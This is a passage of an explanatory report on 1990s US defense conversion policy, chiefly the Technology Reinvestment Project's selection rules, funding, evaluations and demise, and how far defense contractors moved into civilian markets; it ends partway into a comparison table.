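On Long Island, a state project used money from the Commerce and Labor Departments to help 12 defense firms look for commercial customers. It reported 243 new jobs and 458 retained ones. The area had lost 20,000 defense jobs between 1988 and 1993, about 29 times the reported total. The retained jobs are hard to verify because some of those workers might have kept their jobs anyway.

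The Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed six community grants in 1993 and found that three had created permanent civilian jobs for former military and defense personnel. GAO reported that the other three had doubtful value. One provided $4.5 million to turn old buildings into a machining center on a site contaminated with toxic waste. Another spent $1.75 million on a tourist pier, where the jobs would be low-paid summer work unlikely to attract defense workers. The third spent $2 million improving a water system in an area where no new business had committed to moving in. The inspector general blamed loose eligibility rules and proposed tightening them, but the Economic Development Administration disagreed with the proposal.

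### How much of it was conversion?

The Initiative included little conversion in the sense of finding new work for a particular defense plant. The 1992 Act had left out compulsory alternative-use plans, and Clinton's plan did not restore them. Some technology projects and community grants could help a plant enter a civilian market, but most of the money was for other purposes.

Bischak judged that only 12 percent of the $6.8 billion he counted as Pentagon technology spending, or about $0.8 billion, had any real conversion benefit. Adding the $1.3 billion for communities and private-sector workers gives $2.1 billion, about an eighth of the $16.5 billion. This estimate is rough, and Bischak may have been a strict judge because his organization wanted far more civilian investment. The estimate also leaves out the $4.8 billion for technology at civilian agencies. If half of that reached former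 defense firms or their workers, the share would rise to just over a quarter.

The Initiative looks better if conversion means the whole economy's adjustment to smaller military budgets. The $3.4 billion for soldiers and Pentagon employees helped people leave military work, although severance pay does not ensure that they find a civilian job. By this definition, unemployment insurance and the GI Bill were also conversion programs, and they were much larger.

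The Pentagon's technology spending fits best with the aim of merging commercial and military production. If commercial factories could make displays for both cockpits and computers, the Pentagon might pay less for them and have more suppliers. In 1995, Pentagon officials told GAO that the dual-use programs had long-term goals and would continue after the Initiative ended in 1997.

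## How did the Technology Reinvestment Project choose and fund projects?

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) chose its projects through open competitions. Teams of companies, universities and public agencies proposed projects, government reviewers compared the proposals, and the winners usually had to cover at least half the cost. TRP had $480.7 million in fiscal 1993, a small part of the Initiative, but it dealt more directly than most other programs with what defense firms could make and sell.

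Four of TRP's eight programs mainly funded technology development, meaning new dual-use products and manufacturing processes. Two funded deployment, which meant bringing existing technology and better business methods to companies, especially those with 500 or fewer employees. The other two paid colleges to teach more practical manufacturing engineering, and could also support laid-off defense engineers who went back to school.

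### From proposal to award

A council of six agencies ran the competition: the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Transportation Departments, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The director of DARPA, then named the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), chaired the council, and ARPA managed TRP day to day. Schmidt thought it unprecedented for an interagency council to solicit and select projects jointly, and worried that the agencies' methods would clash. ARPA usually picked technologies it considered important to the military and gave its managers wide discretion, while the Commerce Department's technology program accepted proposals from any field and ranked them. TRP combined the two approaches. The council named 11 priority fields, including batteries, shipbuilding and health care, but also considered other proposals that promised broad benefits to the economy.

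The council published its formal call for proposals in May 1993, with a deadline of July 23. It received more than 2,800 proposals requesting $9.0 billion, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). Competition was strongest in technology development, where teams requested about 27 times the money available.

| | Fiscal 1993 funds | Proposals | Amount requested |
|---|---|---|---|
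| Technology development | $262 million | over 1,900 | $7.0 billion |
| Deployment | $190 million | over 550 | $1.5 billion |
| Manufacturing education | $29 million | over 350 | $0.5 billion |

ARPA's director, Gary Denman, formed 28 panels with more than 300 scientists and engineers to review the proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Conversion Has Few Converts So Far*. He had the final say on the winners. The reviewers used weighted criteria that differed by category. For development projects, these included technical merit, the management plan, the benefit to industry and the chance of reaching the market. For deployment projects, they included how many firms the project would serve and how well it would meet the needs of defense suppliers.

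President Clinton announced the first selections in October 1993, covering 41 efforts and 272 organizations, and officials then negotiated terms with each team before funding it, according to Marine Link's *First ARPA Awards Announced*.

Congress tried to choose some of the projects itself. In a report accompanying the 1993 appropriations, it reserved about a quarter of TRP's money for particular technologies or projects. The council refused to comply because the law that created the programs required competition. A House subcommittee then tried to earmark 41 percent of the 1994 money, but Representative George Brown, who opposed earmarks, blocked it.

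### Why the rules were there

The Pentagon had funded dual-use technology in the 1980s, with disappointing commercial results. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, a 1997 article by Jay Stowsky in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how two earlier programs, in integrated circuits and advanced computing, drifted toward military products. Some manufacturers built separate production lines for the military versions. TRP's designers wanted projects that commercial customers would support, so they gave companies the lead and asked industry to help set the research agenda.

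The TRP also required applicants to work in teams. Most TRP officials doubted that defense contractors could succeed in commercial markets on their own, because they had high overheads and were used to contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fee. A commercial partner could teach them marketing and low-cost manufacturing. But collaboration carried a risk that Schmidt had noted in the research consortia of the 1980s. Competing companies may keep their best ideas out of a joint project and contribute only low-priority work.

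Cost sharing was supposed to keep companies from pursuing a bad idea just because the government was paying for it. In two programs the participants' share rose from 50 percent in the first year to 60 percent in the second and 70 percent after that.

However, four of the eight programs let participants count money from other federal agencies toward their share. On a $10 million project, for example, a team could count a $1 million NASA grant toward its $5 million share, so the federal government would pay 60 percent. In some cases, companies could also count research that the Pentagon later partly reimbursed. State and local money counted as private in all eight programs, and California set aside more than $50 million for TRP applicants. TRP's managers said they would prefer proposals backed by the participants' own cash.

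According to Issues in Science and Technology, each TRP dollar attracted an average of $1.33 in nonfederal funds, so TRP paid about 43 percent of the combined total. This suggests that the federal loophole did not make the rule ineffective overall. Participants could contribute staff time, equipment or the rental value of a building as well as cash, and some of the nonfederal money came from states rather than companies.

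Applicants for development projects had to provide evidence that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. This requirement guarded against permanent subsidies, but teams that truly needed the subsidy would have had more trouble meeting it than teams with a convincing business case, which might have gone ahead without TRP. Many winners said the grant had only sped up an investment they already planned.

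Time limits served a similar purpose. Without an end date, a company and its representatives in Congress could come to treat the money as an entitlement. By law, three of the eight programs could support a project for no more than five or six years. The other five had no such limit for individual projects, but TRP's managers made only time-limited grants and set technical milestones in advance. A typical development project ran for 12 to 24 months, and the team could propose extensions of the same length.

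ARPA also wanted to attract companies that avoided Pentagon work because of its accounting and technical-data rules. Since 1989, it had been able to sign agreements outside the normal procurement rules, and it used them widely for TRP. Under these agreements, companies could keep the intellectual property and use ordinary commercial accounting. The government could take over the rights if a company failed to commercialize the technology within an agreed period.

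These agreements had been politically risky before TRP. Craig Fields, ARPA's director in 1990, reportedly lost his post after signing the first one, a $4 million investment in a microchip company, without higher approval. A panel of retired officers and industry experts concluded in the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) that TRP could not have operated without such agreements. ARPA funded the panel's work, but the conclusion is consistent with companies' long-standing complaints about procurement rules.

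### Three rounds of awards

The first competition was by far the largest. It drew 2,844 proposals and produced 212 awards, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, so about one proposal in 13 succeeded. The government announced the winners in four groups. The Los Angeles Times' *State Reaps 38% of Latest Funds for Defense Conversions* reported that the awards totaled $605 million by the last announcement, in February 1994. That was more than the $472 million originally offered, probably because the administration added money from the 1994 budget.

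The average first-round award was therefore about $2.9 million. Stowsky gives an average of $5.8 million for TRP as a whole, with a range from $130,000 to $80 million. His figures may include the participants' contributions.

The second competition opened in April 1994 with about $175 million and a narrower list of seven fields, mostly in information technology, according to Washington Technology's *Driving From Barcalounger To On-Ramp* (1994). It produced 39 awards. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that $200 million in TRP money went toward projects costing $675 million, so TRP paid about 30 percent of the cost.

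The third round, for fiscal 1995, attracted more than 140 proposals and produced 34 awards. Aviation Week's *DOD picks 34 projects for TRP support; cost is $289.1 million* reports the expected cost of completing all 34 as $289.1 million. The odds of winning had improved to nearly one in four, but the round covered only technology development because ARPA had dropped deployment and education, which officials considered less relevant to defense.

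By then Congress had also changed who chose the projects. During the first two rounds, the Army, Navy and Air Force had no representatives on the council and did not help choose the priority fields. For the 1995 round, Congress required the selection panels to have a majority of military service representatives. The Pentagon also had to tell Congress what military need each new project would meet. TRP awarded nearly $1 billion through the three competitions, according to SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits*.

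### Night vision without the cooling

TRP funded projects that moved technology in both directions between military and civilian use. Some were "spin-off" projects, which put military technology to civilian use. In one, a company adapted optics from military surveillance to inspect circuit boards and flat-panel displays for defects. Others were "spin-on" projects, in which the military adopted civilian technology. One used commercial computer simulation to train military surgeons to treat battlefield wounds. Spin-on was becoming more attractive because an aircraft could take up to 20 years to develop, by which time commercial electronics might be well ahead of the parts in its original design.

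A project to make cheaper infrared sensors depended on both. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, puts the project's cost at $11,520,670, including the companies' share. The military's existing night-vision sensors detected heat but needed cooling units to work well, which made them so expensive that the Pentagon mostly reserved them for equipment such as tanks and helicopters. Uncooled sensors could go into support vehicles, rifle scopes and soldiers' goggles if manufacturers could make them cheaply enough.

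According to DARPA's *Uncooled IR detection*, the Pentagon had already shown in the late 1980s that uncooled sensors were practical, and in 1991 it began a project to develop uses such as weapon sights. The TRP project concentrated on manufacturing costs. If factories, road agencies and fire departments also bought the sensors, producers could make more of them at a lower price, and the Army could afford to issue them widely.

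Loral Infrared & Imaging Systems, a defense firm in Lexington, Massachusetts, led the team. Laser Focus World's *Uncooled-infrared-array group receives funding boost* (1995) describes a 24-month plan in which Loral would build the cameras and reduce the cost of the sensors and electronics. Two partners would work on cheaper optics. Honeywell's military avionics business, AGEMA Infrared Systems and Econolite Control Products would test the cameras and demonstrate them to users. The team expected civilian customers to use the cameras to monitor industrial equipment and traffic, and to help firefighters see through smoke.

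TRP funded three approaches to uncooled infrared sensors, including Loral's, so that an early choice would not give one of them an unfair advantage later. Laser Focus World's *ARPA-sponsored team to develop uncooled focal-plane-array silicon detectors* reported that another team, led by Inframetrics and including Honeywell and Rockwell, received $9.2 million.

Loral's infrared business later became part of Sanders, a Lockheed Martin company. McHale describes an uncooled sensor that the Lexington operation built for a miniature reconnaissance aircraft. The technology had found a military use, though not the mass issue to soldiers that TRP had hoped for. In 2003 the Army was still trying to make uncooled sensors cheaper, through a $4.5 million contract with BAE Systems that aimed to cut manufacturing costs to one-eighth of their existing level.

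The civilian market also developed, at least in firefighting. Kreider, Howard and colleagues wrote in *Uncooled infrared arrays sense image scenes* that high costs had long kept infrared sensors in small niches outside the military, and they expected uncooled sensors to change that. Occupational Health & Safety's *USFA, NIST Complete Thermal Imaging Technology Study* (2008) reported that federal researchers were studying the performance of thermal cameras for fire departments and helping to develop a standard for them. TRP may have helped this market grow, but it is hard to say how much, because the Pentagon's earlier programs had already done the basic work and several companies were developing uncooled sensors at the same time.

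### "Operation Restore Jobs"

The White House promoted TRP as a way to replace lost defense jobs. In his April *Remarks at the Technology Reinvestment Project Conference*, Clinton (1993) gave it a second name, "Operation Restore Jobs", and said its "ultimate mission" was to expand high-quality employment and make the country more competitive. In the same speech he asked for help against a Senate filibuster of his economic stimulus package, so he had good reason to emphasize jobs. That August, he said the proposals meant jobs for factory workers as well as engineers and scientists.

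According to Stowsky, the officials who designed and ran TRP never thought of it as a jobs program. Their rules are consistent with his account, since reviewers considered whether a project would benefit the economy but did not rank development proposals by how many laid-off workers they would employ. At a House hearing in July 1993, several members wanted to direct awards to the places that had lost the most from military cuts. Denman insisted on funding the best proposals wherever they came from, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Subcommittee Hears Administration's Defense Conversion Plans* (1993).

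TRP was also far too small to replace the lost jobs. Schmidt estimated that at its 1993 level the program would add about $0.5 billion to federal budgets in 1997, when the defense budget would be $77 billion lower than in 1992. California organizations won about $170 million in the first competition, more than a quarter of the total, but the state had received about $30 billion a year in defense money at the peak of the Reagan buildup.

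TRP also could not create jobs quickly. The Loral project could keep some engineers employed for two years, but factory work would not increase much until civilian customers began buying the sensors. Even a project that passed the five-year test might employ far fewer workers than a defense plant had laid off, because the test required only evidence that the technology could support itself commercially.

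The White House's *Technology Reinvestment Project* web page later described the program in terms much closer to its design. It listed support for industry-led research, cooperation between defense and commercial firms, and a combined civilian and military industrial base, and did not mention jobs.

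## What did the Technology Reinvestment Project achieve, and why did it end?

TRP helped produce some technologies that the military adopted and others that companies sold to civilian customers. It is much less clear how many would have appeared without the program. Congress changed TRP before there were results to judge, and the Pentagon replaced it at the start of fiscal 1997.

### What the evaluators found

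*Assessing the Economic and National Security Benefits from Publicly Funded Technology Investments* (White, Stowsky and Hauger, 1995) summarizes an April 1995 meeting of officials, economists and executives on how to judge programs like TRP. The average project was only 12 to 18 months old, so evaluators could mainly check whether it was meeting its milestones. Congress had asked for figures on jobs and company profits even before ARPA signed the first contracts.

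That spring, GAO looked more narrowly at whether the projects served military needs. According to Cooper, it picked 11 projects at random: nine in technology development, one in deployment and one in education. Its staff read project files, interviewed ARPA managers and military technology experts, and visited companies. GAO called a project's military benefit direct if it met a specific military need, such as a weapon or the process for making one. It called the benefit indirect if the project would expand commercial markets to lower the Pentagon's costs, or preserve part of the defense industry. GAO found that six projects had direct benefits and five had indirect ones.

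Eleven projects are too few to say much about the whole program, since even with a random sample of that size, the true share of direct projects could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. GAO also classified the projects by their aims, because it was too early to know their results. A team led by McDonnell Douglas was developing helicopter gears that could cut weight by 40 percent, but the Army was unlikely to use them until it bought a new version of the Apache helicopter in about 2010. Part of a ship repair project could succeed only if the Navy changed its rules for removing paint.

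Another project in the sample could be seen as either a success or a failure. Hi-Shear Technology made pyrotechnics (small explosive devices) for defense and space programs. It led a $1.6 million project to adapt them into tools for freeing people from crashed cars and collapsed buildings. GAO classed the benefit to the military as indirect, because the project would give work to pyrotechnics experts while defense and space orders were falling. Hi-Shear then decided to use a different technology in one of the tools, and in February 1995 ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000. By May the company was making and selling two metal cutters, and it hoped to sell them to the country's 32,000 fire departments.

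This was a good result for helping a defense firm find civilian customers, but a disappointing one for preserving pyrotechnics skills, which was the military reason for the project. A company entering a new market often finds that its military technology is not the best way to make the product. Because TRP needed a military justification, Hi-Shear lost money for acting on that discovery.

The panel of retired officers and industry experts convened by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies gathered more evidence from companies. Its researchers wrote case studies and sent a questionnaire to every company in a TRP technology development project, and the panel interviewed military and industry leaders. Most projects cited a military need, but the people who would use the equipment had seldom identified that need themselves. The companies were depending mainly on commercial sales. Most products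 were still too immature to judge, so the panel had to "substitute extrapolation for hard data".

The Potomac Institute later carried out a larger review, which covered 112 of the 133 technology development projects. According to SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy, 33 percent of TRP's technologies had gone into military use, compared with an estimated 18 percent for the Pentagon's traditional research. Companies had also brought 33 percent of the projects to the commercial market, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to follow soon. The projects in military use and those already on the market may overlap only partly, so the share that had achieved both by then could be much smaller than 33 percent.

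Even if none of the 21 projects outside the review had gone into military use, the share of projects that did would still be about 28 percent. But the 18 percent is only an estimate, and the comparison may favor TRP because it chose development projects that could plausibly support themselves commercially within five years, while traditional military research includes more work that is far from becoming a product.

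The commercial forecast implies that 94 percent of the projects would reach the market, whereas one successful corporation had told the Defense Conversion Commission that about 60 percent of its new products failed. Reaching the market is easier than making a profit, but the forecast still looks too optimistic.

Most of these evaluators also had ties to the program. DARPA paid for the panel's work and co-sponsored the later review with another Pentagon office. The Potomac Institute credits much of what it learned in that review to the companies, DARPA managers and military officials who had worked on the projects. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon, had advised DARPA on TRP since 1992, and its staff wrote *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) to support the panel. The people closest to a project know it best but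 have reasons to be generous about it, which is a bigger problem for their forecasts than for their reports of past sales.

Stowsky, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 1997, thought it was too soon to say whether TRP had sped up commercial technology. He gave it more credit for being nearly free of pork-barrel projects and for bringing together companies that could learn from each other. For example, Aerojet, a defense contractor, worked with General Motors, Boeing and other potential users on heat-insulating materials called aerogels.

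### Would the companies have invested anyway?

A grant achieves something only if it changes what a company does. Economists call this change additionality. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million developing a camera. If the government pays half and the company builds the same camera on the same schedule, the public has spent $5 million for nothing, even if the camera sells well. So the number of TRP products in use doesn't measure how much TRP achieved.

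TRP could have tried to pay only for work that companies would not do on their own. Stowsky calls this the "but for" test, and it was the easiest way to defend the program to the Pentagon. However, a company is most likely to refuse to pay for features that its commercial customers do not want. In the camera example, the government might end up paying to make the camera survive a battlefield, which would make it a military camera. The Pentagon's dual-use programs of the 1980s had drifted toward military products in much this way.

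Stowsky saw the same danger in the administration's plan to build up an American flat-panel display industry, a separate initiative that ran some of its projects through TRP. The displays had to work in deserts and the Arctic, remain readable in sunlight and night combat, and come in nonstandard sizes. If no one but the military wanted them, civilian companies would keep buying displays abroad.

Some projects fall between these extremes because they could eventually make money but are too risky for a company to pay for alone. TRP's defenders at the IDA meeting said that a project without risk would not need government support. That is a sensible rule, but reviewers could only guess from a proposal how much risk the company would have accepted by itself.

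The companies gave different accounts of what the grants had changed. Most teams the Potomac Institute studied indicated that they would not have done the work without the government, at least not on the same scale. Stowsky reported that many winners said the grants had only sped up their plans. Both answers could be true, since a company that had planned a smaller, slower project could honestly give either. Companies also have an incentive to say that DARPA's money mattered when DARPA is paying for the study.

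Loral's experience suggests that TRP mostly expanded or sped up existing plans. According to White and colleagues, Loral already had a program for storing hospital images digitally, and TRP helped it move on to telemedicine, which could bring a specialist's advice to a battlefield or a remote area. Loral also had an agreement giving it access to Honeywell's uncooled infrared technology before its TRP project began. TRP made it easier to go ahead with the transfer, which was expensive and required changes to some of the technical process.

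TRW's project is harder to classify. The company had developed solid-state lasers mainly for the military, and it used TRP money for early work on showing that the lasers could machine parts precisely for civilian industry. The money also helped its military and commercial divisions work together. The IDA discussion concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether companies would have made such investments anyway.

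TRP's effect is easier to see in EPLARS, a position-location system that the Army had funded but abandoned as too expensive. TRP took it up to reduce the cost, and the Army said it would buy the system if the project met its targets. Since the Army had stopped funding it, there is good reason to think TRP made a difference. But EPLARS was also a military product, so it did little to address Stowsky's worry.

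A better test would have followed the teams that narrowly missed an award and compared them with the narrow winners. The first competition alone left more than 2,600 losing proposals. If most of the narrow losers had gone ahead without TRP, the grants would have changed little. Stowsky reports that several teams formed to apply for TRP stayed together after losing in the first round and won money in later rounds. The competition therefore created some lasting partnerships even among the losers, but this does not show that they could have carried out their projects without a grant.

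### Was it worth paying for speed?

If TRP's main effect was to speed up planned investments, its value depends on what the extra speed was worth. Stowsky thought faster development was a stronger defense of TRP than the "but for" test. The military could use a new technology sooner and at lower cost. A company that reached the market first might also keep control of the improvements that followed, making it harder for foreign competitors to enter.

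Speed probably mattered to TRW, which was worried about losing the market for laser machine tools to Japanese and European companies. But if a grant brings a product forward by one year, the public gains only one extra year of its benefits, and those have to justify the cost of the grant.

For many military uses, getting a technology a year sooner would have made little difference. White and colleagues report that a weapons system took 16 to 18 years from initial concept to first production, so lighter gears that were ready early could wait a decade for a new helicopter. In 2003, years after Loral's project, the Army was still paying to make uncooled sensors cheaper. TRP may have sped up their development, but it had not lowered their cost as far as the Army needed.

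Stowsky also pointed out that a company can benefit from coming second, because it can let foreign rivals pay for the early work and start later with a better understanding of how to make the product. On this view, TRP should have spent more on deployment, which helped manufacturers adopt existing technology, and less on developing new products, but Congress pushed it in the opposite direction.

### Congress gives the armed services control

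The main complaint in Congress was that TRP was too civilian. For example, a project with "BART Train" in its title, after the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, drew criticism in Congress and the press. According to White and colleagues, the project was meant to reduce the cost of location equipment for which the Army was paying about $60,000 per vehicle. The contractor would test the equipment on the trains, among other places.

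Later evidence suggests that the complaint was exaggerated. A 1996 study by Oden, Bischak and Evans-Klock, cited by Powers and Markusen, found that more than 80 percent of the projects had a strong defense focus and estimated that about $280 million of TRP's $1.4 billion had gone to civilian technology. GAO found a much lower military share, 6 projects in 11, but it reserved the label "direct" for projects that met a specific military need. The critics did have a reasonable point about military users. The Potomac panel found that these users had rarely asked for the products TRP was developing.

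In September 1994, a Congress still controlled by Democrats passed a law that, according to Cooper, blocked TRP's fiscal 1995 money until the services' assistant secretaries for research and acquisition became full members of the council that ran the program. The services also had to participate fully in choosing technology fields and judging proposals. Republicans won both houses that November, and in April 1995 Congress added the requirements for military majorities on selection panels and a stated military need for each award.

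ARPA reduced the number of technology fields from 13 to 8 and paired its own managers with military representatives in six of them. It also stopped soliciting deployment and education projects, which had received about a quarter of TRP's money. The Potomac panel put total funding at $846 million for development, $233 million for deployment and $60 million for education. Small suppliers that mainly needed better machinery or business methods lost their most likely source of help from TRP, though large contractors could still compete for development projects.

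The projects were too new to have failed when Congress made these changes, and Stowsky attributes TRP's weakness to politics. Labor and peace groups had supported the program as a way to replace defense jobs, and lost interest when it could not do so quickly. Defense contractors did not necessarily want to team up with commercial companies that might become competitors. Many companies preferred the tax incentives that Republicans were offering, because these were larger and easier to obtain than a competitive grant that required matching money.

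Companies that took part in the TRP were more positive about it. SSTI reports that 93 percent of those in TRP projects found its businesslike methods attractive. But these companies had won awards, so they are not a fair sample of industry. They were also spread across many technologies, so the program had no single industry to lobby for it.

The rules that kept pork-barrel spending out of TRP also gave members of Congress less reason to defend it. Stowsky contrasts TRP with the Commerce Department's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advised small manufacturers through more than 40 centers in over 30 states. Many members had a center in their own state, and the Republican Congress expanded the program.

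The constant changes also made planning difficult. According to the Potomac Institute's history of TRP, each of the three competitions had new procedures and revised instructions. The institute's panel wanted more stability, particularly to help companies pursue their commercial goals.

The Pentagon ended TRP as a separate program after fiscal 1996, although it continued to manage existing projects. Powers and Markusen say that its successor, which they call the Dual-Use Applications Program, aimed only to adapt commercial technology for military use. TRP had also funded civilian uses of military technology. That left the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program to support projects intended mainly to make American industry more competitive.

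TRP had some lasting influence on how the Pentagon bought technology. SSTI reports that several new Pentagon programs adopted TRP's model, including the Dual Use Science and Technology Program. The Potomac Institute says Congress put several conclusions from the institute's panel into the defense authorization law for fiscal 1997. But TRP's successor did not continue the effort to find civilian markets for defense firms.

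### Subsidies without customers

Stowsky, like Powers and Markusen, also criticized TRP's original design for paying companies to develop products without creating civilian customers for them. Stowsky thought this approach could work where a commercial market already existed. Where none existed, demand pull, in which customers' demand drives development, had a better record of turning military technology into civilian products.

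His main example is the integrated circuit. The Pentagon and NASA agreed to buy these chips at premium prices when few other customers could afford them. According to the Potomac panel, the Pentagon accounted for 72 percent of the industry's $85 million market in 1965. Guaranteed sales gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and improve their methods. As chips became cheaper, civilian companies found more uses for them, and the market reached $17.8 billion in 1990. By 1995 the Pentagon accounted for 1 to 3 percent of demand.

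Powers and Markusen describe a similar history in aviation, where the Air Mail Act of 1925 greatly increased the government's demand for flights. They also credit early government orders with helping the computer and communications satellite industries. In these cases, companies could plan production around a customer that had already promised to buy.

TRP did not arrange for government agencies to buy the civilian products it helped develop. One project was developing a turbo alternator for hybrid vehicles, which could make tanks harder to detect with infrared sensors and city buses cleaner and more efficient. Stowsky expected the Pentagon to buy military hybrids, but no plan required or encouraged federal, state or local agencies to buy civilian ones. A manufacturer still had to persuade each bus operator to risk buying a new and probably more expensive vehicle.

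Powers and Markusen thought the missing demand was a major reason TRP created so few jobs. They also pointed to the technologies' long development times, which meant most early jobs were in research rather than production. Labor leaders had tried to make job retention a criterion for judging proposals and to get extra money for companies that kept or added workers. They failed to get either, but won unions the right to apply for funding. A job criterion might have favored firms with more workers to protect, but without orders those firms could not have kept the workers for long after the grant ended.

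Demand pull did not always require large sums. White and colleagues describe how the Pentagon spent $20 million on incentives that helped weapons programs test flat-panel displays and buy them early. More than $200 million worth of the displays were going into systems that would otherwise have used older screens. The incentives were cheap because the programs were already buying screens and mainly needed help with the cost of switching. This was much easier inside the Pentagon, which already had the buyers and the budget.

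Civilian procurement was politically much harder. Congress could pay high prices for chips because the armed forces needed them for national defense, but a hybrid bus had to compete with cheaper buses that already worked. Stowsky noted that paying premium prices for civilian goods would also have conflicted with the administration's effort to make government purchasing more like commercial buying. Money was scarce, too. Clinton had promised during his 1992 campaign to invest in intelligent vehicles and pollution control, but Powers and Markusen write that the officials who put deficit reduction first largely prevailed.

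Integrated circuits may also have been an unusually favorable case. Their price fell quickly as production grew, and the military wanted them whether or not a civilian market developed. A transport agency that guaranteed orders for hybrid buses could not have known that costs would fall as fast, and might have kept paying extra for years. Powers and Markusen still thought the risk was worth taking for alternative-fuel vehicles, efficient lighting and solar power, and proposed building those markets through regulation as well as government purchasing.

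## How far did defense contractors move into civilian markets?

Most large contractors did not replace their lost military sales with new civilian ones. Some bought competitors and became more specialized in defense, while others sold their defense divisions and left the business. Many of their suppliers depended much less on the Pentagon, but they already had commercial customers before the drawdown.

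### What a falling defense share can hide

The most common measure of a contractor's progress was its defense dependence, the share of its sales that came from defense. That share can fall without any conversion. Suppose a firm has $70 million in defense sales and $30 million in civilian sales. If it sells a defense division with $40 million in sales, its dependence drops from 70 to 50 percent, even though its civilian sales have not grown and the division still makes weapons under its new owner.

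Several other events would have produced the same 50 percent:

| What happens to the firm | Defense sales ($ million) | Civilian sales ($ million) | Defense dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Sells $40 million of defense business | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Loses $40 million of defense orders | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Buys a civilian company with $40 million in sales | 70 | 70 | 50% |
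| Switches $20 million of production to civilian goods | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Only the last case is conversion in the sense of putting a defense plant to civilian use. The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because a firm that sells its civilian divisions becomes more dependent on defense even if it wins no new contracts.

A better measure would track a firm's civilian sales in inflation-adjusted dollars and exclude any business it bought or sold. None of the main studies does all of this, but several report dollars instead of shares, and one examines individual plants, where corporate mergers matter less.

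Some sales outside the Pentagon are arms exports, which reduce a contractor's dependence on the US military but leave its factories making weapons. According to Powers and Markusen, the US share of the world arms market grew from about a quarter to about half between 1985 and 1995, while the market shrank by more than half. Those figures imply that American arms exports stayed roughly level or fell slightly, so they could soften the loss of Pentagon orders but not make up for it.

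### The large contractors in dollars

The six business units that GAO studied showed little sign of moving successfully into new markets. Their sales and employment had already fallen sharply by 1993, and they expected further declines that would leave sales 50 to 73 percent below their 1980s peaks after inflation, with an average fall of about 55 percent. GAO did not report civilian sales separately, but if these units had been finding large civilian markets, their total sales would have fallen much less.

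GAO chose units that worked mainly on defense, so these figures would not include any civilian business a parent company was building in another division. Such growth might have been good for shareholders, but it would not have kept the defense plants busy.

Civilian sales grew at some large contractors, mostly before the deepest cuts. *Defense Drawdown* (Platt, 1993), a staff paper for the Defense Conversion Commission, followed the ten companies in a stock-market index of aerospace and defense firms. From 1987 to 1991, their defense sales stayed at about $62 billion a year, while their other sales grew by almost 12 percent a year. By 1991, the two were nearly equal. These figures imply that nondefense sales rose from about $40 billion to $62 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation, and that defense fell from 61 to 50 percent of total sales. Selling off defense divisions cannot explain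 the lower share, because defense sales did not fall.

Much of the growth probably came from airliners. The ten companies were almost certainly Boeing, United Technologies, McDonnell Douglas and seven other big contractors, because their combined 1991 revenues nearly match the group's total. If so, Boeing alone accounted for more than a third of the nondefense sales. An airliner boom helps a company that already makes airliners without helping a missile plant find a civilian product. Even after the boom, the ten companies were slightly more dependent on defense than in 1981, when the figure was 46 percent.

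The longest comparison is *The Effect of Product Demand Decline on Investments in Innovations* (Gribbin, Qian and Zhong, 2012). It started with 56 companies from the Pentagon's 1989 list of its 100 largest contractors and compared 1984 to 1989 with 1993 to 1998. Defense sales and defense dependence fell significantly. Median total sales fell about 12 percent, from $4.9 billion to $4.4 billion in 1998 dollars, but this drop was not statistically significant. Gribbin and colleagues concluded that the companies had generally kept up their total sales by shifting some capacity to commercial markets.

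This is the best evidence that large contractors as a group found other customers, but it probably overstates how much they converted. Fourteen of the 56 companies had dropped out of the sample by 1998, some through mergers, so the later figures describe only the survivors. A survivor that bought another company's civilian business would seem to have built it itself. The study also counted only sales to the US government as defense sales, so weapons sold directly to other countries would look like commercial business. Even among the survivors, the median workforce fell from about 38,000 to 28,500.

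Powers and Markusen found that the combined sales of nine major contractors fell by only 5.7 percent between 1989 and 1997, while their employment fell by more than 11 percent. The companies' results varied widely. Northrop Grumman's sales fell 15 percent after inflation and its workforce 26 percent. Lockheed Martin's sales rose 35 percent, but its workforce grew by only 8 percent. Lockheed Martin had bought most of Loral in 1996, so some of its growth came from acquired business. By 1997, eight large contractors accounted for two-thirds of the Pentagon's purchases of defense products, compared with 17 before the mergers.

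### Spending on research and new products

Companies moving into a new market usually have to spend more on developing products, but the contractors mostly spent less. The six units GAO studied had already cut spending on bidding and self-directed research deeply by 1993, and they forecast that the cuts would reach 41 to 84 percent. At four of the six, this spending generally rose and fell with sales.

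One would expect that pattern from research that served the military business. Contractors recovered part of its cost through the overhead they charged on production contracts, so they were less likely to recover it when production orders fell. The figures also include the cost of preparing bids, which would fall anyway if the Pentagon started fewer programs. A unit could therefore have spent more on a civilian project even as its total spending fell, but it would have had less money to do so.

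Two of the units had formal programs to limit capital spending. One approved new investment only if it was needed to fulfill existing contracts, meet environmental law or safety standards, or make a specific new product. So managers could still propose a civilian product, but they would have had to compete for a much smaller budget.

Gribbin and colleagues found the same trend across whole companies. Research and capital spending were both lower relative to sales from 1993 to 1998 than in the 1980s. Returns on assets also fell, mainly because sales per dollar of assets declined. These results suggest that the contractors were not investing heavily to win more civilian sales.

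### Two groups of contractors in 1996

Some large contractors did convert. *Defense Conversion* (Oden and Markusen, 1996), a Christian Science Monitor article written after three years of research on defense firms, praised Rockwell, Hughes Aircraft and TRW for putting money and staff into turning aerospace and communications technology into civilian products. Each had reduced its dependence on military sales to less than 40 percent. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Loral, Litton and McDonnell Douglas were each still more than 70 percent dependent, and were buying competitors or otherwise fighting for position in the shrinking defense market.

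Platt's paper makes it possible to check how much had changed, because it lists the share of each company's 1991 revenue that came from defense and space:

| Company | Defense and space share, 1991 | Military share reported in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
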